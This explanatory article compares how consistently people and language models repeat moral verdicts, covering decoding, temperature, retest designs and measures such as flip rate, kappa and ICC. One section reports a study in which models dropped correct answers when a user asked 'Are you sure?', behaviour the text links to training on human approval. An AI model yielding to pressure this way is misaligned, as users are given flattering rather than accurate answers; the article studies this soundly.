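# How consistent are language models' moral verdicts, compared with people asked the same question twice?

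## What does it mean for a moral verdict to be reliable?

Reliability, in psychology and statistics, is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it under the same conditions. A moral verdict is reliable in this sense to the extent that a respondent gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Psychologists have tested this in people since at least the 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun running similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by sending a model the same question many times. The two kinds of result are harder to compare than they seem, because a model does not produce its second answer the way a person does.

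In the footbridge case, for example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which will kill him but save the five. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the case in a 1976 paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Psychologists now use it routinely and class it as a sacrificial dilemma, a scenario in which someone must give up one thing of value (here a life) to save another.

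The story and the question "Should you push him?" together make up one moral item. The verdict is the answer, once reduced to a category or a rating. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used the footbridge as one of six dilemmas and collected verdicts on a seven-point scale, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 as "Neither".

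Suppose a participant called Anna rates the trolley dilemma with the man on the bridge 6 one Monday and 3 the next. Suppose also that someone pastes the same dilemma into a language model, asks for one word, and gets "No", then pastes the identical text into a new conversation and gets "Yes". These answers are invented, but changes like these do happen. Both respondents changed sides, although the dilemma stayed the same. Anna's change is a reversal, meaning that her rating crossed the midpoint of the scale. A move from 6 to 7 would not have been a reversal, because both ratings are on the same side.

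### Reliability, correctness and agreement

Test–retest reliability is the degree to which respondents give the same answers to the same items on two occasions. For people, researchers usually report it as the correlation between the first and second ratings, which is near 1 when the first ratings closely predict the second and near 0 when they don't predict them at all. Estimating it takes many respondents or many items, so Anna's single reversal is weak evidence about her own reliability and no evidence about people's reliability in general.

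The gap between the two occasions has to be a compromise. If it is too short, people may remember their earlier answers. *Stable Across Time and Targets?*, a retest study of a test of emotional understanding, cautions that memory for repeated material can strengthen the apparent agreement. If the gap is long, something may happen in the meantime that really changes people's answers. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on building attitude scales, describes a gap of two to four weeks and gives the example of a well-publicised act of hostility towards a minority, which could lower its members' scores on a scale of positive self-identity before they answer again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong chose six to eight days and changed the characters' names between sessions to make participants less likely to recognise the dilemmas.

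A reliable verdict isn't necessarily correct. A pupil who answers 54 every time someone asks for seven times eight is perfectly reliable and always wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models trained on moral argument, makes the same distinction. It measures consistency by reversing the order of the options and checking whether the verdict stays the same, which differs slightly from a plain repeat because the prompt has changed. It measures validity by whether a judgment withstands the user's own framing and whether it matches a reference answer. The reference answers come from fables, which have morals attached, whereas the footbridge dilemma has no such built-in answer.

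Still, instability limits how often a respondent can be correct, even where nobody knows the right answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If a respondent says "No" to the footbridge item 70% of the time and "Yes" 30% of the time, they are right at most 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. The argument assumes that moral questions have correct answers, so someone who regards moral verdicts as tastes can reject it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong have in mind a sense of "correct" that suits moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, or quasi-realism, which treats moral claims as expressions of attitude but still allows people to call them true.

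Agreement between respondents is also different from reliability, and is the easiest to mistake for it. If 100 people answer the footbridge item once and 70 say "No", all 100 may have settled views and would answer identically next week, or each may have a 70% chance of saying "No" on any given day. A single survey cannot distinguish these cases, because both produce a split of about 70 to 30. Asking the same people again would, because many would change their answers if they were wavering and none would if their views were settled.

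A split among people looks much like a split among a model's repeated answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios, pooled their answers as if they came from a single respondent, and treated the share of people choosing an option as the human counterpart of a model's probability of choosing it. This is a reasonable way to test whether context sways people and models to a similar degree, which was the paper's purpose. But the share reflects how people differ from one another. It can't show whether any one of them would have given the same answer a week later, so it can't replace a retest.

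### How a language model produces a verdict

Language models generate text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, describes how a model produces each token. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token, which is added to the text, and the cycle repeats.

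The footbridge prompt asks for a one-word answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "No" and 0.3 to "Yes", ignoring the small probability a real model would give to other tokens. A decoder that samples draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks "No" if the number is below 0.7 and "Yes" otherwise. The model may therefore have given two different answers above only because the draw changed, with the same probabilities both times.

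The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output behaves like random numbers but follows entirely from its starting state. A number called the seed sets that state. If the seed, model, text, software and hardware all stay the same, the generator produces the same draws and the model gives the same answer, token for token. Someone could therefore replay the model's "Yes" indefinitely, which nobody can do with Anna's 3. Hydari and Iqbal add that some commercial services offer a seed setting but describe the resulting repeatability as best-effort, since the systems behind the service can change.

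Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. Each probability p becomes p raised to the power 1/T, and the results are then rescaled so that they sum to 1:

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / [ p(1)^(1/T) + p(2)^(1/T) + … + p(K)^(1/T) ]

Here p(i) is the probability of token i at temperature 1, q(i) is its probability at temperature T, and K is the size of the vocabulary. Software usually computes q by dividing every score by T before applying softmax, which is how Hydari and Iqbal write it. The two forms are equivalent because each p is proportional to e raised to the token's score, so p^(1/T) is proportional to e raised to the score divided by T, and the rescaling removes the constant. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) derives the power form as the solution to an optimisation problem.

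At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2. The footbridge probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58, and dividing by that sum gives 0.84 and 0.16. Other temperatures work the same way:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label data, gives 0.3 as its example of a low temperature and 1 as its example of a high one. A researcher would get "Yes" from this same model about once in 17 tries at 0.3 and about once in three tries at 1.

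Temperature never changes which token is most probable, only how much more probable it is than the others. A model that assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to each of two verdicts will do so at every temperature above zero. A low temperature therefore improves consistency least on items close to that balance, and dilemmas are likely to be among them.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. A temperature of 0 is supposed to do this. The formula is undefined at 0, because 1/T would mean dividing by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts the setting treats it as a special instruction to decode greedily or nearly so. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule picks one, typically the one listed first in the vocabulary. With greedy decoding, the example model should answer "No" every time, although it still gives "Yes" a probability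 of 0.3. Whether greedy decoding removes instability or only hides it is a separate question.

Settings other than temperature can have the same effect. Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, both footbridge verdicts remain possible. With a threshold of 0.6, only "No" is kept, so the model cannot answer "Yes" even with sampling on and a temperature of 1.

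The analysis above applies to one-word answers. Many models write out some reasoning before they reach a verdict, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that the decoder selects this reasoning one token at a time, whether or not the user can see it. An early draw changes the text from which the model computes everything after it. One run might begin with the five lives and another with the man on the bridge, and they may end on opposite sides. The power formula still holds for each token but not for the verdict as a whole, so it takes an experiment, rather than the table above, to find out how much a lower temperature will steady a model that reasons at length.

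### Why repeat answers matter when there is no answer key

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the footbridge dilemma has no agreed answer to check a verdict against. How often a verdict repeats is one of the few things researchers can measure without first settling the ethics. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give four reasons for caring about whether verdicts repeat, but they wrote about people, and the reasons do not all apply equally well to models.

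Many psychologists think that moral values keep a person's judgments consistent across situations, so that someone who condemns a lie because she values honesty will also condemn lies on other topics and to other listeners. Asking her about exactly the same case twice is the least demanding test of this view. If her verdict changes within a week, it is hard to maintain that a stable value was behind it.

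People generally accept that a diner may order pasta one day and pizza the next, but they may call someone inconsistent for judging capital punishment immoral one day and not immoral the next without a reason. Philosophers generally approve of revising a moral judgment after learning something or hearing a good argument, but a retest score alone does not distinguish those changes from arbitrary ones.

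The third reason is that moral philosophers often test general theories against judgments about particular cases. In the most widely used version of this method, reflective equilibrium, they adjust principles and case judgments to each other until they fit together. A theory that fits Anna's verdict on the first Monday will not fit her verdict on the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this change to a disagreement between two equally competent people, where many philosophers think that neither judgment deserves full trust. Anna's case is, if anything, worse, because both judgments come from the same person and neither can be discounted as the work of a less competent judge.

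Their last reason is about inferring traits, and it applies almost unchanged to models. Psychologists use sacrificial dilemmas to measure how utilitarian a person is, meaning how far the person judges acts by their total consequences. If the person would have answered differently a week later, one sitting is poor evidence of a lasting disposition. A researcher who asks a model the footbridge question once, gets "Yes", and classifies the model as utilitarian risks the same error. With the probabilities in the example above, the researcher would make that error three times in ten.

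## Is sampling a model twice like asking a person twice?

Asking Anna again simply means having her rate the same dilemma a week later. With a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as asking again. There are at least five options, which differ in what they hold constant between the two answers.

| Way of asking again | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| New draw at the same settings | Model version, prompt, temperature | Random numbers |
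| New seed | Model version, prompt, temperature | Random numbers, in a way someone can replay |
| New temperature | Model version, prompt | Probability of each verdict, random numbers |
| Same prompt weeks later | Prompt, temperature | Random numbers, possibly the model version and the software around it |
| Same question later in one conversation | Model version, temperature | The text the model reads, which now includes its first answer, and random numbers |

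Drawing a second answer is nearly the same as changing the seed, because the software normally picks a new seed for each call unless the user sets one. Reusing the first seed would only reproduce the first answer.

Changing the temperature changes the probability of each verdict. If the example model gives one footbridge verdict at temperature 1 and the other at 0.3, we can't tell whether chance or the change in temperature was responsible. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of how psychologists study language models, treats this as a threat to experiments, because a cultural difference that is significant at temperature 0.7 may disappear at 0.

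Sending the same prompt weeks later looks most like Anna's retest, but the company may have replaced the model in the meantime. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March may respond quite differently from GPT-4 in September. Researchers can reduce this risk by using dated versions, as Takemoto (2023) did in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* with the 13 June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Moral Machine asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. A larger follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, measured how far each model's preferences were from the human average. The distance was 0.6 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models. A researcher who asked "the latest model" before and after that change would have tested two different systems. An update doesn't always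 change the answers, though. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions.

### Where the comparison holds

Researchers often describe human decisions with a logit model, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on how far its score exceeds the score of the alternative. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a version called the Bradley–Terry model. Their participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. For each participant the model is:

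ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = Σ β(F) × [ A(F) − B(F) ]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing patient A and patient B. F runs over eight features of the patients, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. A(F) and B(F) are the two patients' values on feature F, and β(F) is the weight the participant gives that feature.

Suppose a participant's weights are 0.35 for each dependent child and 0.05 for each year of life gained. Patient A has three more children than B, B would gain four more years than A, and they are otherwise alike. The weighted sum is (3 × 0.35) − (4 × 0.05) = 0.85, so P(A) is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 0.70.

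The footbridge model arrives at 0.70 in the same way. When there are only two possible answers, softmax with a temperature reduces to:

P("No") = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Here g is the gap between the scores of "No" and "Yes", and T is the temperature. A gap of 0.85 at temperature 1 gives a probability of 0.70. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. Doubling all the kidney participant's weights would affect her choices in the same way, so a low temperature corresponds to a person whose preferences are strong relative to the noise in her decisions. A researcher can't separate the strength of her preferences from the amount of noise using her choices alone, because they depend only on the ratio of the two. With a model, the researcher sets the temperature directly.

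A single number p, the probability of giving a particular verdict on a particular item, can thus describe either a person or a model. This is still true of a model that reasons at length, since some share of its possible runs ends in "No". The logit model also gives a measure of difficulty. The closer the sum is to zero, the closer p is to 0.5, and so the harder the comparison. Keswani and colleagues found that participants repeated their answers less often on comparisons that were harder by this measure.

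### Where it breaks down

People and models can share a formula but change their answers for different reasons. Anna's second answer may differ by chance, because p is below 1, or because p itself has changed. Keswani and colleagues found evidence that p can change. They fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, and the predictions of these fitted models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Noise in the choices would make any two fits disagree somewhat, even if the person's weights had stayed the same, but that alone would not explain a decline with time. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features as the study went on, while others just seemed erratic.

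Between two fresh calls to the same version of a model, p stays the same apart from small numerical differences in the computation. The model's parameters don't change, and it has no memory of the earlier call. (Some chat products save notes from earlier conversations, so a researcher would have to switch that feature off.) The model doesn't tire over 60 kidney comparisons or think about them afterwards. Researchers would have to measure how often people change a moral verdict for a good reason. A model never does so between fresh calls, at least if a good reason means something learnt since the first answer. It may write out different reasons on the second run, but that difference comes from random sampling.

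Drift usually makes people change their answers more often, while memory makes them change less often. If Anna has a p of 0.7 but half the time remembers last week's answer and repeats it, she will change sides half as often as a model with the same p. A human retest therefore measures noise, drift and memory together, while two fresh draws from a model measure only noise. To measure only noise in people, an experiment would need them to forget the question and answer it again in exactly the same frame of mind, which no experiment can arrange.

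Researchers try to limit the effect of memory by disguising the repeated question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names, and Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. Model retests usually send identical text, and they need no disguise because a fresh call contains nothing from the earlier one.

Disguising a repeated question also changes it, and models can be very sensitive to small changes. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg reversed many of the moral preferences models had shown in Moral Machine scenarios just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Lin classes this as a failure of parallel-forms reliability (consistency across equivalent versions of a question) and distinguishes it from test–retest reliability. Human studies can't separate the two so cleanly. For example, a participant who changed her answer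 in the kidney study may have been influenced by which patient was on the left. Repeating the exact prompt is therefore an easier test than the one people took, and a fair comparison would make the same name changes and shuffles in the model's prompts.

### Asking again in the same conversation

The most natural way to ask a chatbot again is to send a follow-up message. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the ChatGPT of the time and several other models, using questions with fixed answers. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers asked "Are you sure?", disagreed, or suggested a wrong answer. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, "Are you sure?" cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 67% to 22%.

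A plain retest would not produce such a fall. If the model had drawn again from the same probabilities, it should have repeated at least 67% of its right answers on average, because the questions it got right the first time tend to be ones where the right answer was likely. It repeated only 33%. Accuracy also fell from 62% to 19% at temperature 0, where there should be no random draw. The difference was that the input now included the model's own answer followed by a challenge, and Lin describes how training on human approval can teach models to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. A pupil whose teacher asks "Are you sure?" may also take the question as a hint that the answer was wrong.

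Xie and colleagues were therefore measuring how readily models yield to pressure. That matters for moral verdicts too, and in a broad test of knowledge ChatGPT stuck to its answers less well on moral scenarios than on high-school government and politics. But resistance to pressure is different from retest reliability, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

Repeating the question without any challenge doesn't solve the problem, because the first verdict is still part of the text. Lin notes that this creates pressure towards coherence, so later answers may match the first even if some superficial feature of the prompt produced it. In a long session, though, recent text can outweigh earlier text and lead the model to contradict itself. Keswani and colleagues also repeated items within a session, but hid the repeats among 60 comparisons. A model with the whole session in its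 context still has its earlier answer word for word.

### A retest definition for models

Lin defines test–retest reliability for models as the stability of responses when someone repeats the same prompt, with identical versions and settings, across sessions or time intervals. This excludes changing the temperature, updating the model and repeating the question within one conversation, which leaves new draws from the same model. New draws are the right choice among the five candidates, but the definition needs two adjustments.

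The random seed has to be free to vary between samples. If it is held fixed along with the other settings, every model will repeat its first answer and appear perfectly reliable, at least on a machine that behaves identically each time.

The other difference is the interval between the two askings, which human studies have to choose with care. For a fixed model version, calls a second apart and calls a month apart sample from the same probability p, so the interval has no effect. Waiting is useful only for detecting that the provider has changed the model without saying so, and by Lin's definition a comparison across that change is no longer a retest.

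Lin also points out that reliability is highest at temperature 0, which may be the setting least representative of ordinary use. A model's reliability figure therefore means little without the temperature, a setting that has no equivalent when people are retested.

### One respondent or a population?

A hundred samples from one model look a lot like a hundred survey responses, and some researchers treat them that way. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) prompted each model many times on the same dilemma and compared the distribution of its answers with that of human judgments. In one variant, each prompt described a person of a different age and gender, and in another, the answers came from a panel of models.

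A panel of models contains several respondents, but repeated draws from one model all come from the same respondent. The draws share one value of p, whereas each person has their own. Lin gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions as if they were 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow. If 700 of the 1,000 are "No", the researcher knows that model's p to within a few percentage points, but has still sampled only one respondent.

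Comparing how much a model's answers vary across repeated samples with how much answers vary between people can make the model look steadier than people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 30 behaviours ten times each, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and reported the standard deviations beside those of human raters. On the original wordings, the human standard deviations range from 1.0 to 2.4, while the model's are 0.26 or lower on 29 of the 30 items. But each person rated each item only once, so the human standard deviations reflect differences between people.

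The remaining item, giving one's coat to someone when it is cold, is more informative about retesting. The model's mean rating was 3.04, with a standard deviation of 2.47. Nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4 would produce those figures. If that is what happened, the model condemned the act in one of ten answers and praised it in the rest, unless the −4 was a formatting error.

Giving each call a different persona doesn't make the responses equivalent to those of a population either. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models judge a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. Each model gave 200 valid responses per condition at temperature 0.8, and each call specified the persona's age, gender and whether they were a student. Most of the 200 sets of answers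 in each condition were distinct, but a 15.7-year difference in the persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the doctor's sense of duty did not vary in two of the four conditions.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found both too little variation and variation of the wrong kind. One small model, Qwen3-4B, showed no variation on 17 of 131 moral items. Other models varied more, but the assigned persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral answers.

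*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more optimistic about simulated participants, but it too treats lack of diversity as a central challenge. Its example is a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 points and get 20 extra if they ask for exactly one fewer than their opponent. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied much more and had a median of 17.

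The distinction also affects how to read Takemoto's results. Takemoto used up to 50,000 scenarios per model to calculate how strongly each model favoured, for example, pedestrians over passengers, then compared these preferences with worldwide averages of human answers. The models' preferences were often stronger, and Takemoto suggested that models may be more uncompromising than people. But averaging across people can make their preferences look milder than they are. If 60% of people would always spare the pedestrians and 40% would always spare the passengers, the average shows a mild preference for pedestrians that nobody holds. Finding out whether the models are unusually uncompromising would require comparing them with individuals.

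Lin concludes that models are neither individual participants, whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average, nor populations of people who vary independently. That is a good reason to check a statistical method's assumptions before applying it to models. For a retest, though, a model is close enough to one respondent if "respondent" means a particular model version with a particular prompt and temperature, not just a model name. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also put Moral Machine scenarios to GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it preferred to spare fewer characters, whereas Takemoto had found that it preferred to spare more. The researchers suspected that the instructions caused the difference, since Takemoto's prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving" and theirs did not, but they didn't test this.

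## How is consistency measured, and which figures can be compared?

Suppose a person or model answers "No" to a question with two possible answers with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. The respondent's consistency on that question depends only on p, but researchers summarise it in several ways, so the same respondent can score 90% on one measure, 73% on another and 18% on a third.

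### Four measures of a two-way verdict

The flip rate is the probability that two answers differ. "No" followed by "Yes" has probability p(1 − p), and so does "Yes" followed by "No", which gives:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The unanimity rate over three runs is the probability that all three answers agree. Three "No" answers have probability p³ and three "Yes" answers (1 − p)³, and the sum simplifies to:

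unanimity over three runs = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

The modal share is the larger of p and 1 − p. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) call it response stability in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In their example, a participant who picks the same kidney patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. With two options, the modal share cannot fall below 50%, because one option must get at least half the answers.

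Normalized entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the available categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used it on models that had to assign blame in disputes from a Reddit forum:

normalized entropy = −[ p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(K) ln p(K) ] / ln K

Here K is the number of categories and p(k) is the share of answers in category k. An empty category contributes nothing. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread equally over all K categories.

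| p | Flip rate | Unanimity, three runs | Modal share | Normalized entropy (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 37% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 73% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 0.98 | 4% | 94% | 98% | 0.14 |

A model that is "90% stable" gives its most common answer 90% of the time. If it is asked the same question twice, its two answers will differ nearly 20% of the time, because either one could be the unusual answer.

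The entropy column applies only to items with two categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five verdicts, so they divided by ln 5 instead of ln 2. On their scale, a respondent who splits 90 to 10 between two of the five verdicts has an entropy of 0.20 instead of 0.47.

### From three runs to a flip rate

Many model studies run each item three times and report how often all three answers agree. If the answers split two against one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. A split item therefore has an observed flip rate of two thirds and a unanimous item has a flip rate of zero, so across all items:

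flip rate = 2/3 × (1 − unanimity rate)

If a model gives three identical answers on 880 of 1,000 items, 12% of the items are not unanimous and the flip rate is two thirds of that, or 8%. This rule assumes that no item gets three different answers, which is always true with two categories. With more categories, all three pairs of answers can disagree, so we have to add one third of the share of items that got three different answers. If 30 of the 120 non-unanimous items did, the flip rate would be 9%.

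Van Nuenen and Sachdeva define the "noise floor" as the share of items that are not unanimous across three runs, which is one and a half times the flip rate. They compare it with how often a verdict changed after they edited the story, counting a change when one answer to the edited story differs from the majority of three answers to the original. The two figures aren't directly comparable. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10%, three answers to the original story would not be unanimous 27% of the time, but a single new answer to the same story would differ from their majority only 12% of the time. An edit could therefore double the rate of changed verdicts and still seem to be within the noise.

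### Averages over many items

Studies usually publish an average over many items, each with its own p. The two-thirds rule still holds for the averages, since the flip rate and the non-unanimous share are both fixed multiples of p(1 − p). But the average modal share doesn't determine the average flip rate. For example, ten dilemmas might have an average modal share of 90%. If p is 0.9 on all of them, the average flip rate is 18%. If the respondent always gives the same verdict on eight and gives each verdict half the time on the other two, the average flip rate is 10%.

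If there are two options and the average modal share is m, the flip rate must be between 1 − m and 2m(1 − m). A published average is enough to calculate this range, but narrowing it requires the item-by-item results.

### Why a few answers look too consistent

If you toss a fair coin three times, the most frequent side comes up three times with probability 1/4 and twice with probability 3/4. Its expected share is therefore (1/4 × 100%) + (3/4 × 67%) = 75%, although both sides are equally likely on each toss. With ten tosses the expected share is 62%, and with 100 it is 54%. These shares exceed 50% because we pick the most frequent side after seeing the results, so any chance imbalance raises its share.

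If a respondent answers a two-way question three times and gives one of the answers with probability p, the expected modal share is 1 − p(1 − p). A respondent with a p of 0.7 therefore scores 79% on average instead of 70%. Asking a person three times and a model 100 times would make the person look steadier even if p were the same for both. Entropy estimated from few answers also makes respondents look too consistent. A fair coin has an entropy of 1.00, but the average estimate is 0.69 from three tosses and 0.92 from ten.

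The flip rate has no such bias if we calculate it from pairs of answers. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a study of how often classifiers trained on different samples of data disagree about the same case, gives the formula:

estimated flip rate = 2 × B0 × B1 / [ B(B − 1) ]

The study estimates the chance that two answers to the same question differ as 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)), where B is the number of answers and B0 and B1 are the numbers in each category. It defines self-consistency as one minus this estimate. For eight "No" and two "Yes" answers, the estimate is 32/90, or 36%. The simpler formula 2p(1 − p), with the observed share of 0.8 as p, would give only 32%, because it also counts each answer paired with itself, and those pairs always agree.

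With three tosses of the coin, the pair formula gives 0 a quarter of the time and 67% otherwise. These estimates average to the correct 50%, but no single estimate equals it. Three answers per item are therefore enough to estimate an average flip rate over hundreds of items, but not to identify which items are unstable.

### What a correlation across people measures

The correlation in human retest studies is usually Pearson's:

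r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The sums run over participants, x and y are a participant's first and second ratings, and x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings in the first and second sessions. The formula uses the difference between each person's rating and the group average, so the result depends on how much the group disagrees.

Suppose 100 people answer two dilemmas twice. Nearly everyone says "No" to one of them and the other divides the group evenly. With "No" coded as 0 and "Yes" as 1, the results might be:

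| | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | "No" then "Yes" | "Yes" then "No" | Flip rate | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided dilemma | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 0.29 |
| Evenly divided dilemma | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 0.84 |

Eight people change their answer on each dilemma. But on the lopsided one, only two of the six people who first said "Yes" say it again, so knowing who said "Yes" the first time is little help in predicting who will say it the second time. On the evenly divided one, 46 of the 50 who first said "Yes" repeat it.

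If the same share of people, s, says "Yes" on both occasions, the two figures are linked exactly:

flip rate = 2s(1 − s)(1 − r)

A correlation of 0.6 means a flip rate of 20% if the group's verdicts split evenly but 7% if they split 90 to 10, so a published correlation can't be converted to a flip rate unless the split is known. An uneven split may explain why the transplant dilemma in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study had the fewest reversals of the six dilemmas between the first two sessions but also the second-lowest correlation.

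Pearson's correlation also ignores a shift that affects everyone equally. If five people rate a dilemma 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a week later 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, r is exactly 1 although nobody repeated a rating. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take account of this. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it as:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

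The five people's ICC, in its "absolute agreement" version, is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.83. The "consistency" version leaves out the variance between sessions (0.5) and gives 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all the single-score versions, because a consistency figure above the agreement figure indicates a systematic shift.

Both versions still have the variance between people in the numerator. Hedge and colleagues point out that reliability in this sense falls when people become more alike, even if the measurement error stays the same. They call this a paradox because experimenters want people to be alike. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Nearly everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, so the effect replicates very well. However, *Reliability and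 statistical power* (2026) notes that its retest correlation is often low.

Cohen's kappa does for categories what the ICC does for ratings. It compares observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

*Beyond kappa* shows how to calculate Pe. For each category, we multiply its shares on the two occasions, then add up the products. On the lopsided dilemma, 6% say "Yes" each time, so Pe is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. On the evenly divided dilemma, Pe is 0.5. Po is 0.92 for both dilemmas, so kappa is 0.29 on the lopsided one and 0.84 on the evenly divided one. Both kappas match the correlations because the share of "Yes" answers is the same on both occasions.

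*High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. Whether it is a problem depends on the purpose. The flip rate is the right figure for how often a verdict changes, but a psychologist who wants to identify the utilitarians in a group needs the unusual answers to repeat, and on the lopsided dilemma they mostly don't. More generally, Lin notes that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a measure with a retest correlation of 0.49 can correlate with something else at 0.70 at most.

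### Why the correlation does not carry over to one model

The numerator of the ICC is the variance between respondents, so it is zero for a single model, however consistent that model is. Kappa has the same problem. If a model gives one of two possible verdicts on an item with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is also the agreement expected by chance, so the true kappa is 0 both for a model with a p of 0.98, which changes its verdict between two answers about 4% of the time, and for one with a p of 0.5, which changes it half the time.

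Studies that report a correlation for models must therefore get their spread from something else. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gets it from personas, by giving the model descriptions of different people and repeating the same questions several times for each. Its ICC shows how far answers differ between personas compared with how far they differ between repeated calls for the same persona. A model that ignored the descriptions and gave almost the same answer every time would be highly consistent but have an ICC near 0, because the little variation left would be random. The study also reports how often pairs of answers match exactly and how often all three runs agree, which would reveal that consistency.

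*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives each model the same questionnaire five times, correlates the answers across items for each of the ten pairs of runs, and averages the results. A high figure means that the model rated the same items highly from one run to another. The figure depends on which items are chosen, just as a correlation across people depends on which people are chosen.

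Suppose a model's ratings vary by about one point from run to run, an error variance of 1. If a questionnaire ranges from murder to giving a stranger directions, the variance between items might be 4 and the reliability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If all the items are hard dilemmas that the model rates close to the middle, the variance between items might be 0.25 and the reliability 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20. The model is equally noisy in both cases. So a correlation of 0.80 across items for a model and 0.66 across people for one dilemma would not show that the model was more consistent than the people.

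Human data can have this problem too if researchers pool many people's answers to many items. People agree that murder is worse than queue-jumping, and this agreement alone would produce a high correlation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting each item's average, separately for each occasion, before correlating people's answers.

Differences between models are a third source of spread. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds near-perfect correlations between runs, but cautions that these are fundamentally different from human test–retest reliability. The correlations show that differences between models persist across runs, but they don't show that any model repeats its individual answers.

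Averaging adds to the difficulty, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who says "Yes" to the footbridge and "No" to the transplant, then swaps both answers, has the same average both times. If five dilemmas each have a retest correlation of 0.3 and measure the same disposition equally well, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation for their average:

5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68

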